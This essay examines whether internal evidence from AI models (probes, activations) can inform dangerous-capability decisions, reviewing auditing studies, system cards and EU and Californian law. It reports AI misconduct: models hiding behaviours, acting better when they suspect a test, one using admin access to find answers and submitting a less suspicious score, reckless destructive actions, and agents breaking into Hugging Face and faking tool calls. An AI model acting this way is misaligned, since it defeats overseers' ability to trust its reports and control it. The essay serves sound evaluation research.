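Internal tools ranked lower in a larger set of tests. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a bias against AI regulation, and to deny it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make up to ten guesses at the end of each attempt. It succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0 percent with the best behavioural tool, which used a second model to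 write many varied openings for the tested model to complete.

How much the internal tools helped depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. On the easiest group, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2 percent to an average of 46.9 percent. On the models trained hardest against confessing, the rate was 3 to 4 points lower with the tools. Steering a model towards honesty was harmful overall, because the steered models admitted to faults they did not have and the agent pursued them. In other cases the tool found the right clue but the agent could not interpret it. For one model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder listed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking about puzzles.

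Internal tools did sometimes help. In one group of models, the agent found the bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts through conversation, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. It succeeded in 15 with each of two behavioural tools.

In an earlier blind test cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and three of four human teams found it. Internal tools have succeeded in such tests partly because auditors had access to the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar test without that access, in which an AI auditor had to find the motive behind a model's dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. The auditor succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time when it could read activations translated into text, and less than 3 percent of the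 time when it could not, even with other internal tools.

The tests with planted objectives and behaviours cannot provide a false-alarm rate, because every model in them had something to find. An agent with ten guesses also has little reason to conclude that a model has nothing hidden in it. All these tests concern secrets, habits, motives, or sandbagging on ordinary benchmarks, so none of them measures how well an internal method detects expertise in a dangerous subject.

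### What specialists currently think

Researchers who work on internal methods are cautious about relying on them. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that behavioural testing handles badly. They list false confidence, based on a partial or mistaken understanding of a model, among the field's risks. They also regard behavioural safeguards as weak against a model that behaves well only to deceive its developers.

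Anthropic also tries to confirm findings from its own method for translating activations into text by independent means before fully trusting them. Its interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand networks completely and towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including monitors that inspect activations directly (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team had turned from full reverse-engineering to more practical problems by December 2025 (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

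Even so, the need for internal methods is growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, assessors will learn less from what a model writes and will have to depend more on tools that their own developers do not fully trust. The developers' doubts are mostly about using these tools to catch misbehaviour, where a wrong reading can prompt a closer look. A threshold decision is harder to reverse, so I expect them to be at least as cautious about using the tools for that.

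### What a positive reading is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of the models a company might test have some dangerous knowledge, and that a probe flags 80 percent of the models that have it and 20 percent of those that don't. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have the knowledge, and the probe flags 80 of them. It also flags 180 of the other 900. So only 80 of the 260 flagged models, or 31 percent, have the knowledge.

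In general, if p is the probability before the test, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, then

probability after a positive reading = s·p / [s·p + f·(1 − p)]

If the false alarm rate falls to 5 percent, there are 45 false positives instead of 180, and the probability that a model with a positive reading has the knowledge rises to 64 percent. After a negative reading from the original probe, the probability is about 3 percent, because 20 models with the knowledge and 720 without it test negative. The table also includes a company that already thinks its model is as likely as not to have the knowledge, perhaps because the previous model came close to the threshold.

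| Probability before the test | False-alarm rate | After a positive reading | After a negative reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 31% | 3% |
| 10% | 5% | 64% | 2% |
| 50% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 50% | 5% | 94% | 17% |

The 3 percent figure is low largely because the probability was only 10 percent before the test. A company that started from even odds would still face a one-in-five chance that the model has the knowledge after the same negative reading, which is a poor basis for ruling that out. The value of a negative reading also depends on the probe's sensitivity. If the probe flagged only 20 percent of the models with the knowledge, the same as its false-alarm rate, its readings would not change the probability at all.

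A second positive reading from an equally good probe would raise the probability from 31 percent to 64 percent, but only if the two probes made their mistakes independently. Two probes trained on the same virology questions would probably both learn any shortcut in the wording, so the second reading would add very little. A different kind of evidence, such as a jump in the model's score after training on a few harmless examples, would add more.

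All these figures give the probability that the model holds the knowledge. The chance that it could give a novice dangerous help is probably lower.

### Why the error rates are unknown

To measure a false-alarm rate, researchers need many models that they know to be innocent. Even a probe that raised no false alarms would have to be tested on about 59 innocent models before anyone could be 95 percent confident that its false-alarm rate was below 5 percent. Taylor and colleagues had three in the main game. The 59 models would also have to be reasonably independent, but most research of this kind uses variants of a few open models.

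There are far fewer than 59 frontier models, and nobody has an answer key for any of them. Assessors usually establish that a model lacks some knowledge by trying hard to elicit it and failing, but an internal method is most useful when they doubt that their elicitation was good enough. A probe's accuracy on one model is also an imperfect guide to its accuracy on the next, because directions in the activations change meaning between models and researchers have to retrain the probe.

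A probe's error rates are harder to measure on dangerous subjects, because few people are qualified to write and label the questions, and a good set of answers is itself hazardous. Researchers can safely plant a secret word in a model to test a probe, but planting a working knowledge of weapons would create the capability that the thresholds exist to control. They therefore use harmless biology as a stand-in, and they don't know how well a probe's error rates on it predict those on the dangerous subject.

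The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data come closest to models known to lack dangerous knowledge. But there are only a few of them, and a probe that worked on them would still need testing on much larger models.

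## How evaluators have used evidence from internals

Developers have begun to use internal evidence despite these doubts. Anthropic has reported it since at least Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 in its system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. It has mainly used the evidence to check whether a model recognised that it was being tested, and to judge the model's honesty and goals. When companies decide whether a model has a dangerous ability, they cite its behaviour.

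### Whether the model recognised the test

A behavioural test means little if the model behaves well only because it knows it is being tested. Anthropic studied this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with honeypots, invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. As Henry (2026) summarises in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, the model took the misaligned action in none of 100 scenarios, but in more than 80 percent of them it said it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers then looked for directions in the model's activations that might represent this suspicion. They found some by comparing a sentence that called the scenario fictional with one that called it real. When they steered the model away from these directions, it mentioned tests less often, and with some directions the rate of misaligned actions rose to 8 or 9 percent. Steering along random directions had neither effect.

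If the 100 scenarios were a random sample, a result of zero would normally let a tester conclude with 95 percent confidence that the true rate was below about 3 percent. The highest rates under steering were well above that, so the result of zero probably depended in part on the model recognising the test.

In one scenario in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model had to train a content filter in competition with others, and had access to real users' data marked "Do Not Use". It normally refused to use the data. When the researchers suppressed a feature they had labelled "fake or suspicious content", the model used the data and acknowledged that it was breaking the rules.

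Anthropic did not conclude that the model was secretly hostile, because recognising a test might simply remind a model of its principles, and the steered model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. The features also explained little of the model's ordinary behaviour. Anthropic collected 1,000 responses from an earlier version without steering. Among those that did not mention a test, the features predicted which were misaligned only slightly better than chance.

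Anthropic concluded from this work that tests should be more realistic, and it recommended that white-box audits, which examine a model's activations or weights, become a standard part of safety testing before release. Its experiment measured the model's conduct, but a company could run the same experiment on a capability test. If suppressing the features raised a model's score on the 200 virology questions, the company would have behavioural evidence that the original score was too low.

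For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic measured how often test awareness seemed to affect the model's choices. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings linked the model's awareness of the test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. The objection seems fair, because the 43 percent figure doesn't show how much the model's behaviour changed, whereas the Sonnet 4.5 results showed roughly how much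 worse that model behaved when its awareness was suppressed.

A simple behavioural test can supply some of the evidence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the start of a honeypot prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, took the forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of attempts without the line and 7 percent with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57 and 53 percent. The result comes from a single environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

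### Honesty and goals

Anthropic also reads activations to work out what a model was doing when it misbehaved. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network and used it, with other tools, to examine behaviours of interest. A later model, Mythos 5, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic reports that its interpretability analyses indicate the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. A transcript may not show this, because a model that knowingly breaks a rule can produce the same transcript as one that misunderstood the rule. The model's awareness affects how far to trust it, but is not evidence of what it can do.

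Even in judging trustworthiness, Anthropic based the change it has explained most clearly on behaviour. When it released Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic relies partly on the alignment assessment to argue that its models have no severe hidden misalignment, and lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than it believes.

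### Whether a dangerous capability is present

Anthropic gives different kinds of reasons for its threshold decisions. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places the model at the lower of the company's two biological thresholds but below the higher one, because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the evaluations and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold. On automated AI research, Anthropic judged that the model was far from able to replace its own researchers, and it had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of development. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic based its biological assessment on automated evaluations, such as designing RNA sequences, and its AI research assessment on tasks.

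Anthropic came closest to needing internal evidence when it checked whether Mythos Preview had been sandbagging on the dangerous-capability tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 1,000 transcripts for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort. Of these, 403 came from non-biological tests of the final model and 597 from biological tests of a version trained not to refuse. A researcher then read the twenty highest-scoring transcripts, all from AI research tasks.

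In one of these the researcher found possible sandbagging. Mythos Preview had to train a model to make predictions, and it used administrator access to find the correct answers. It could then have submitted predictions with an error close to zero, but it reasoned that this would look suspicious. After some wavering, it submitted a version with an error of 0.89, which was still unfairly good. Anthropic does not regard this as a central example of sandbagging, because the model's stated motive was to avoid suspicion of cheating rather than to seem less capable. It adds that this judgment depends on how far the model's written reasoning can be trusted.

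Anthropic, which describes its check as lightweight, found nothing suspicious in the biological transcripts. This is some reassurance, but the check could only catch sandbagging that left traces in the text. In the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, investigators found nothing wrong when they read the transcripts of Cedar, a password-locked model.

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos Preview could keep a secret. It gave the model a password to protect, even in its written reasoning, and had an AI investigator try to extract it in 50 attempts. No Claude model in the test was particularly good at protecting the password over long conversations. Results like these gave Anthropic moderate confidence that Mythos Preview could not hide a coherent set of bad goals from its alignment assessment. They are weaker evidence against hidden knowledge. A model that sandbags has to give wrong answers,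 which may be easier than withstanding a long interrogation, and a model that isn't deliberately hiding its knowledge has no secret for an interrogator to extract.

OpenAI uses activations to safeguard its models after deciding which capability thresholds they meet. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and none as High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI placed them below the Critical level in cybersecurity because in testing they could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. It then fitted the two stronger models, Sol and Terra, with classifiers that read their activations on sensitive subjects and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. These classifiers are part of the safeguards the High rating requires, and OpenAI does not present them as a reason for the rating.

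It is unclear whether Google has ever used evidence from a model's internals in a threshold decision. Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind gave a reason for caution in a December 2025 passage that Henry quotes. They judged that most current methods have trouble with the behaviours that now matter most, which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning. A test of whether a model can plan the production of a weapon would involve all three.

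Internal evidence therefore seems to have played little or no part in threshold decisions so far. Going by the reasons the companies give, none of the decisions described here rests on it. It may still have mattered, because a company states its main reasons, and a probe result could influence an expert on the panel without being listed. The closest case comes from outside the companies, where Wei and colleagues treated their probe results for the DNA model Evo 2 as evidence about biological risk, but no threshold depended on them.

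### What outside evaluators could inspect

Outside evaluators have mostly had less access to models than the companies' own staff. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public record up to January 2026 and found that evaluators could often query a model and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning, but could not examine its activations or weights. According to their review, no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private.

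The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo was concerned that the model's low rates of deception might reflect its awareness of being tested. The model's behaviour alone made this suspicion reasonable, but Apollo would have needed access to the activations to check it by steering the model, as Anthropic did.

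The Institute has seen more of the companies' safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it and its American counterpart several versions of their safety classifiers, along with classifier scores and lists of known vulnerabilities. An evaluator can use these to test whether a dangerous answer would reach the user, but they give no information about knowledge the model never expresses. In its auditing game, the Institute did use internal methods to look for hidden abilities, but on models prepared for the purpose.

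METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has obtained written reasoning from OpenAI and, once, a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own results. It got its most extensive access after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI. Henry, who develops probes and so has a stake in the matter, points out that the visitors' evidence consisted of what the agents had written.

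METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists two main sources of data: a copy of the message board that the agents had set up without permission, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. METR also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. It could not query the main model behind the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and closed it to its own researchers too. According to Henry, the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" do not appear in the report's 91 pages.

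Relying on text was risky because the agents expected a grader to read their transcripts, and many of them researched how to alter the record. METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which the agent ran a different command from the one shown. All of these were small experiments, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better fakes. The transcripts were also too long for people to read in the time available, so METR had to delegate much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that the analysis agents had misled it.

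Activations would have given the investigators a partly independent check. Anyone with the weights can usually recompute them by running a transcript through the model again, but METR could not do that because this model was inaccessible to it. Even with access, the check would have been limited, because if an agent had edited its transcript after the event, the recomputed activations would have reflected the edited text.

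METR's task was to explain what the agents did and why, and none of its seven questions concerned a capability threshold. The incident is therefore weak evidence about what METR would want when assessing a dangerous ability. Still, what METR wants for later investigations is also mostly behavioural. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents, none of which requires reading activations.

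### Levels of access

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that a rigorous outside audit requires more than the ability to query a model, partly because query-based methods had proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off). Charnock and colleagues, including Casper, add that no sample of prompts can cover everything a user might type, so the result depends heavily on the evaluator's skill at elicitation. They propose three levels of access, each including the one before, and match them to the standards for "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice.

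| Level | Access to the model | What an evaluator could test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries before release, written reasoning, earlier versions, a version that does not refuse, the option to switch off filters | Whether the model shows the ability once refusals and filters are out of the way |
| 2 | Further training on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model samples its words, the probabilities of its outputs, the responses of safety filters | Whether a little training restores a hidden skill, and whether the model favours right answers that it rarely writes |
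| 3 | Full access to activations and to gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would affect its output; training towards any objective the evaluator chooses; full access to filters | Whether a probe can find the knowledge, and whether changing the activations changes the answers |

The levels also differ in the information that comes with the model. At the first level, evaluators would learn which hazardous topics the training data included. At the third, they would receive a detailed breakdown of the data and the company's full internal reports. This information would help them interpret a probe. For example, if they knew that the developer had filtered out virology papers, they would have more reason to suspect that the probe had learned a shortcut.

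Under this scheme, an evaluator with Level 2 access could retrain the model from the opening example but could not run the probe. Charnock and colleagues class merely observing activations as an intermediate form of access but leave it out of Level 2. This omission may matter less than it seems for finding hidden abilities, because Level 2 would permit training on a single correct answer, which exposed more in the auditing game than any internal method did. Charnock and colleagues consider Level 2 clearly feasible for the companies today, because a controlled interface and legal agreements would contain most of the security risk.

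Level 3 carries more risk because an evaluator who can read activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct parts of the model, and possibly its weights. Companies could reduce this risk by keeping the model on their own servers or having evaluators work on site, as METR did. Without Level 3 access, however, outsiders cannot directly check what a company reports about a model's internals. If a company ran the virology probe and left the result out of its report, or published a reassuring result from a badly trained probe, an evaluator limited to Level 2 could only look for the same knowledge by other means.

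Time is also a constraint. Charnock and colleagues want at least 20 business days for the first two levels and more for the third. A useful probe needs labelled questions, control tasks and a test on held-out data. Even with full access to the activations, an evaluator would struggle to complete these in a week, the time Anthropic allowed for Sonnet 4.5.

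## How laws and official codes treat non-behavioural evidence

A company can refuse to show its model's activations to an outside evaluator, but European law may require it to show them to a regulator. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, also bases some duties on the amount of computation used to train a model, rather than on its behaviour. A model trained with more than a fixed amount counts as one of the most capable unless its developer can show otherwise.

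### The compute presumption

The rule applies to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as of July 2026, sets the figure at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training computation is commonly estimated at six operations per weight for each token of training text. By that estimate, a model with 100 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ operations, or 1.2 × 10²⁵, slightly above the figure.

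The law presumes that such a model has "high impact capabilities", meaning that they match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. It then classifies the model as posing systemic risk. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The presumption does not keep the model off the market.

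A model below the figure can still fall into the class if "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks" show that it has high-impact capabilities. A probe could count as such a tool, though this is an inference from the wording. A probe result would still be hard to use, because high-impact capabilities are defined by comparison with those "recorded" in the most advanced models, and developers have recorded those almost entirely through behavioural tests.

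The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model itself, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the seven criteria the Commission must consider. They are the number of weights, the training data, the training computation, the kinds of input and output, the results of benchmarks and other capability evaluations, the number of business users and the number of registered end-users. Only the criterion on benchmarks and evaluations is mainly about what the model can do, and none mentions activations. The Commission can amend the list, so it could add a measure based on internals. However, a recital, one of the explanatory statements that precede the Act's rules, says thresholds and tools should be "strong predictors" of capability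 and risk, a high standard that internal readings do not yet meet.

A provider that wants to contest the presumption has to follow a procedure set out in the European Commission's *Article 52* and explained in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025):

1. The provider estimates the computation before the main training run. If the estimate passes the figure, the provider notifies the Commission within two weeks, giving the number and how it reached it.
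2. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It bears the burden of proof. It should include actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises adding anything else that bears on capability, such as the model's architecture or how the provider selected the training data.
3. The Commission decides whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The further the model exceeds the figure, the harder this is likely to be. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission sends a draft decision and lets the provider respond.
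4. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, because contesting does not suspend them. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment only once six months have passed since the designation, and only for reasons that have arisen since then.

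The Commission does not accept safeguards, whether planned or in place, as a reason to exempt a model with high-impact capabilities. This matters for latent knowledge because a provider probably could not rely on refusal training to get an exemption.

The other detail is that a provider that wins its case must notify the Commission again if it learns that the decision rested on substantially incomplete or misleading information. Suppose a company argued that its model was weak, citing its poor score on the 200 virology questions, and left out the probe that was right 80 percent of the time. The Commission might treat the omission as a reason to reopen the decision. This is an inference, and the company could reasonably reply that the dispute is about the model's general capabilities and that one probe in one subject might not be substantial.

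The Commission admits that computation is an imperfect proxy for capability. In its guidelines, it defends the measure because a provider can estimate it fairly easily and it combines the size of the model and of its training data in a single number. A provider can also know the number before training begins. A probe has none of these advantages, and its error rates are unknown. The compute rule is thus a precedent for a legal trigger that does not depend on behaviour, but a weaker precedent for one that depends on expert interpretation.

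Even this simple proxy has become outdated. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice had assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. In July 2025 they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to explore thresholds based partly on capability. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update.

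The rule also misses some models that matter for biology. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. Evo 2 is a DNA model whose activations predicted the effects of viral mutations better than its outputs did. Because it generates genetic sequences, these rules probably don't cover it, whatever a probe finds in it.

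### Risk tiers and evaluation methods in the Code of Practice

The Act describes the duties of providers of systemic-risk models only in general terms. The EU's Code of Practice gives the details, and its Safety and Security chapter covers dangerous capabilities. Signing the Code is voluntary, and a provider can demonstrate compliance in other ways (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

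Signatories must divide each systemic risk into tiers, which work much like capability thresholds. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, Measure 4.1 requires tiers that are measurable and defined in terms of capabilities. Signatories may add propensities, risk estimates or "other suitable metrics". They must define at least one tier that the model has not reached. For some risks, signatories may use other criteria instead of tiers, but not for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation.

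A company could therefore include a probe's accuracy in a biological tier as an additional metric. It could not define the tier by that accuracy alone, because the tier has to describe what the model can do, and a probe measures what the model encodes. This too is an inference, as the chapter does not discuss probes.

Measure 3.2 lists examples of evaluation methods:

- question sets, tasks and benchmarks
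- adversarial testing
- studies of human uplift
- "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a trait that researchers want to study
- simulations
- stand-ins for tests that would involve classified material

All of these are mainly behavioural, although researchers often also study the internals of model organisms. The list is not exhaustive, and signatories have to use methods that are at least state of the art, which the chapter defines as the forefront of relevant research. If internal methods became clearly better than behavioural ones at finding hidden expertise, a signatory might have to use them. The UK AI Security Institute's auditing game suggests that internal methods are not yet clearly better.

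Appendix 3.2 comes closer to the problem of latent knowledge by requiring evaluators to minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model, such as sandbagging. It suggests using more computing time, better tools and scaffolds, prompt engineering and further training. At a minimum, evaluators must match the elicitation skill of the people who might misuse the model. The chapter's definition of deception includes a model detecting a test and underperforming. A model that fails because nobody found the right prompt is not deceptive in this sense, but the duty to minimise under-elicitation still covers it.

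### Where the Code mentions internals

The chapter does not use the word "interpretability". Four passages refer to a model's inner workings or to aspects of it that are hard for outsiders to see, but none makes a finding about either one grounds for placing a model in a higher tier.

| Passage | What it covers | Duty created by a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 3.4, resources for evaluators | Evaluation teams get adequate access to the model, including activations and gradients "as appropriate" | None; the duty is to give access |
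| Glossary, internal validity | A company can support a test result with techniques that increase transparency, such as written reasoning that represents the model's "inner workings" | None; this is an optional way to show that a test is sound |
| Appendix 1.3, sources of risk | A lack of appropriate explainability or transparency is a potential source of systemic risk | The company considers it when identifying risks |
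| Measure 3.5, monitoring after release | Companies may monitor features that outsiders cannot see, such as hidden written reasoning | The company considers whether to update its risk report |

Appendix 3.4 is the only passage that mentions activations, and it applies to the company's own evaluators and, through Appendix 3.5, to independent ones. The chapter defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so a company could argue that evaluators don't need activations if further training would answer the same question. The company must also consider the security risk of deeper access. After release, Measure 3.5 provides for outside evaluators to receive the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards and any available written reasoning, but it does not mention activations.

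### Duties that a finding could set off

An internal finding can still matter under provisions that never mention internals. The effects described here are inferences from their wording.

Non-behavioural evidence has its clearest effect on the safety margin. Measure 4.1 requires a signatory deciding whether a risk is acceptable to leave a margin for the limitations of its assessments, but does not fix the margin's size. The chapter gives under-elicitation as an example of such a limitation. If a probe finds knowledge that the model fails to show on a test, that is evidence of under-elicitation. The signatory would have to take that evidence into account, but it could do so by trying harder to elicit the knowledge and showing that it never produced a useful answer.

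A company that had run the probe as part of its risk assessment would probably also have to report the result. Before release, each signatory sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. Under Measure 7.3, the report must contain "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". The chapter defines a model evaluation as a technique for assessing systemic risk and does not limit the term to tests of outputs. The virology probe would fit that definition if the company had used it to assess biological risk. If an interpretability researcher came across the same result while studying something else, the work might not count as an evaluation, and the company could argue that Measure 7.3 did not apply.

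A finding could also cause a company to lose an exemption. Signatories do not need independent evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that it is materially riskier. Suppose the new model scored the same as its predecessor on the 200 questions, but a probe that had been at chance on the old model reached 80 percent on the new one. If the company had confirmed that the probe was not exploiting the wording of the questions, it would struggle to argue that there were no such grounds.

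After release, Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been materially undermined. The chapter gives the example of a development suggesting that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate. The signatory would then repeat the full risk assessment within a reasonable time and give the AI Office the new report within five business days of approving it. If it concluded that the risk was no longer acceptable, it would have to restrict or withdraw the model, or take other adequate measures, before proceeding. A finding from internal inspection could therefore trigger a reassessment, but any restriction would depend on the result of that reassessment.

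The chapter's recitals are its most cautious passages. One invokes the precautionary principle for risks where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. Latent knowledge fits that description, but the recital calls only for companies to extrapolate from trends in adoption and research when they identify risks, not to treat uncertain evidence as proof of a capability. Another recital accepts methods below the state of the art only where they can "conclusively" rule a risk out. A company that relied on a simple multiple-choice test would find it harder to claim that it had done so once results from a credible probe contradicted the test.

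Recitals guide how readers interpret the commitments but do not add to them. The precautionary recital therefore supports a broad reading of Measures 4.1 and 7.6, but a regulator would probably have to base any objection on the measures or the Act.

### What the Commission can inspect

The Commission could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It can also demand the documents that providers have to keep and, according to SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), any additional information it needs to assess compliance. Such a demand could cover the results of a probe that the provider had already run.

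*Article 92* also allows the European Commission to evaluate the model itself when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when the AI Office wants to investigate systemic risks. It mentions access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code, but does not make clear how deep that access can go.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) settled most of that uncertainty. Depending on the aims of the evaluation, the European Commission may ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it, and access "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". It may also ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider may not impose technical limits that materially impede an appropriate evaluation, and the Commission can have the provider switch off logs that would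 record what the evaluators did.

The regulation very likely covers activations, although it does not use the word, because a model's activations are part of its state while it processes an input, and anyone with the weights and suitable software can compute them. Evaluators could run a probe by inspecting the state, and could steer the model or remove a direction by modifying it. The power thus appears to match or exceed the deepest of the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed for outside evaluators. The ability to switch off logs would also help if evaluators had written confidential virology questions, since the company could not use the logs to train its model on them.

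*Article 93* allows the European Commission to request mitigation measures when an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, and to request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It does not limit the evidence to behaviour, but a provider could plausibly object that a probe alone did not substantiate a concern about what people could do with the model. The objection would be much weaker if the Commission had also trained the model on a few harmless examples and then obtained correct answers. This is again an inference about how the provision might apply.

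Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act. Latent knowledge in a model is not itself a breach, but leaving it out of a required risk assessment might be.

The first known investigations concern behaviour. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had hacked Hugging Face and three other firms, and that formal proceedings could open that month. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers this conduct, partly because of an exclusion for models used in research before release.

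The same dispute affects internal evidence, because a company would often find latent knowledge before release. The Commission's guidelines adopt the broad view that a model's life begins with its main training run and that its provider has to assess risks from then on. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. A provider that found latent knowledge in a research model it never released might have no obligations to the Commission.

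### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. As in Europe, coverage depends on training computation, but the Californian law gives developers no procedure for arguing that a model is too weak to count.

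SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several kinds of conduct, including expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon. The word "foreseeable" suggests that a developer might have to consider a probe result even if the model had never given a dangerous answer. The definition excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in substantially similar form, which suggests that a probe that recovered only textbook virology would be weak evidence of a catastrophic risk.

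The statute sets no capability thresholds. Each large developer has to publish and follow a framework that describes how it defines and assesses its own. When it releases a new model, it publishes a summary of the risk assessments done under the framework and their results. Whether a company has to disclose an internal finding therefore depends largely on what its framework says. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not specify in their frameworks how much weight internal evidence carries, so a company could plausibly argue that a probe was a research result and not part of the assessment.

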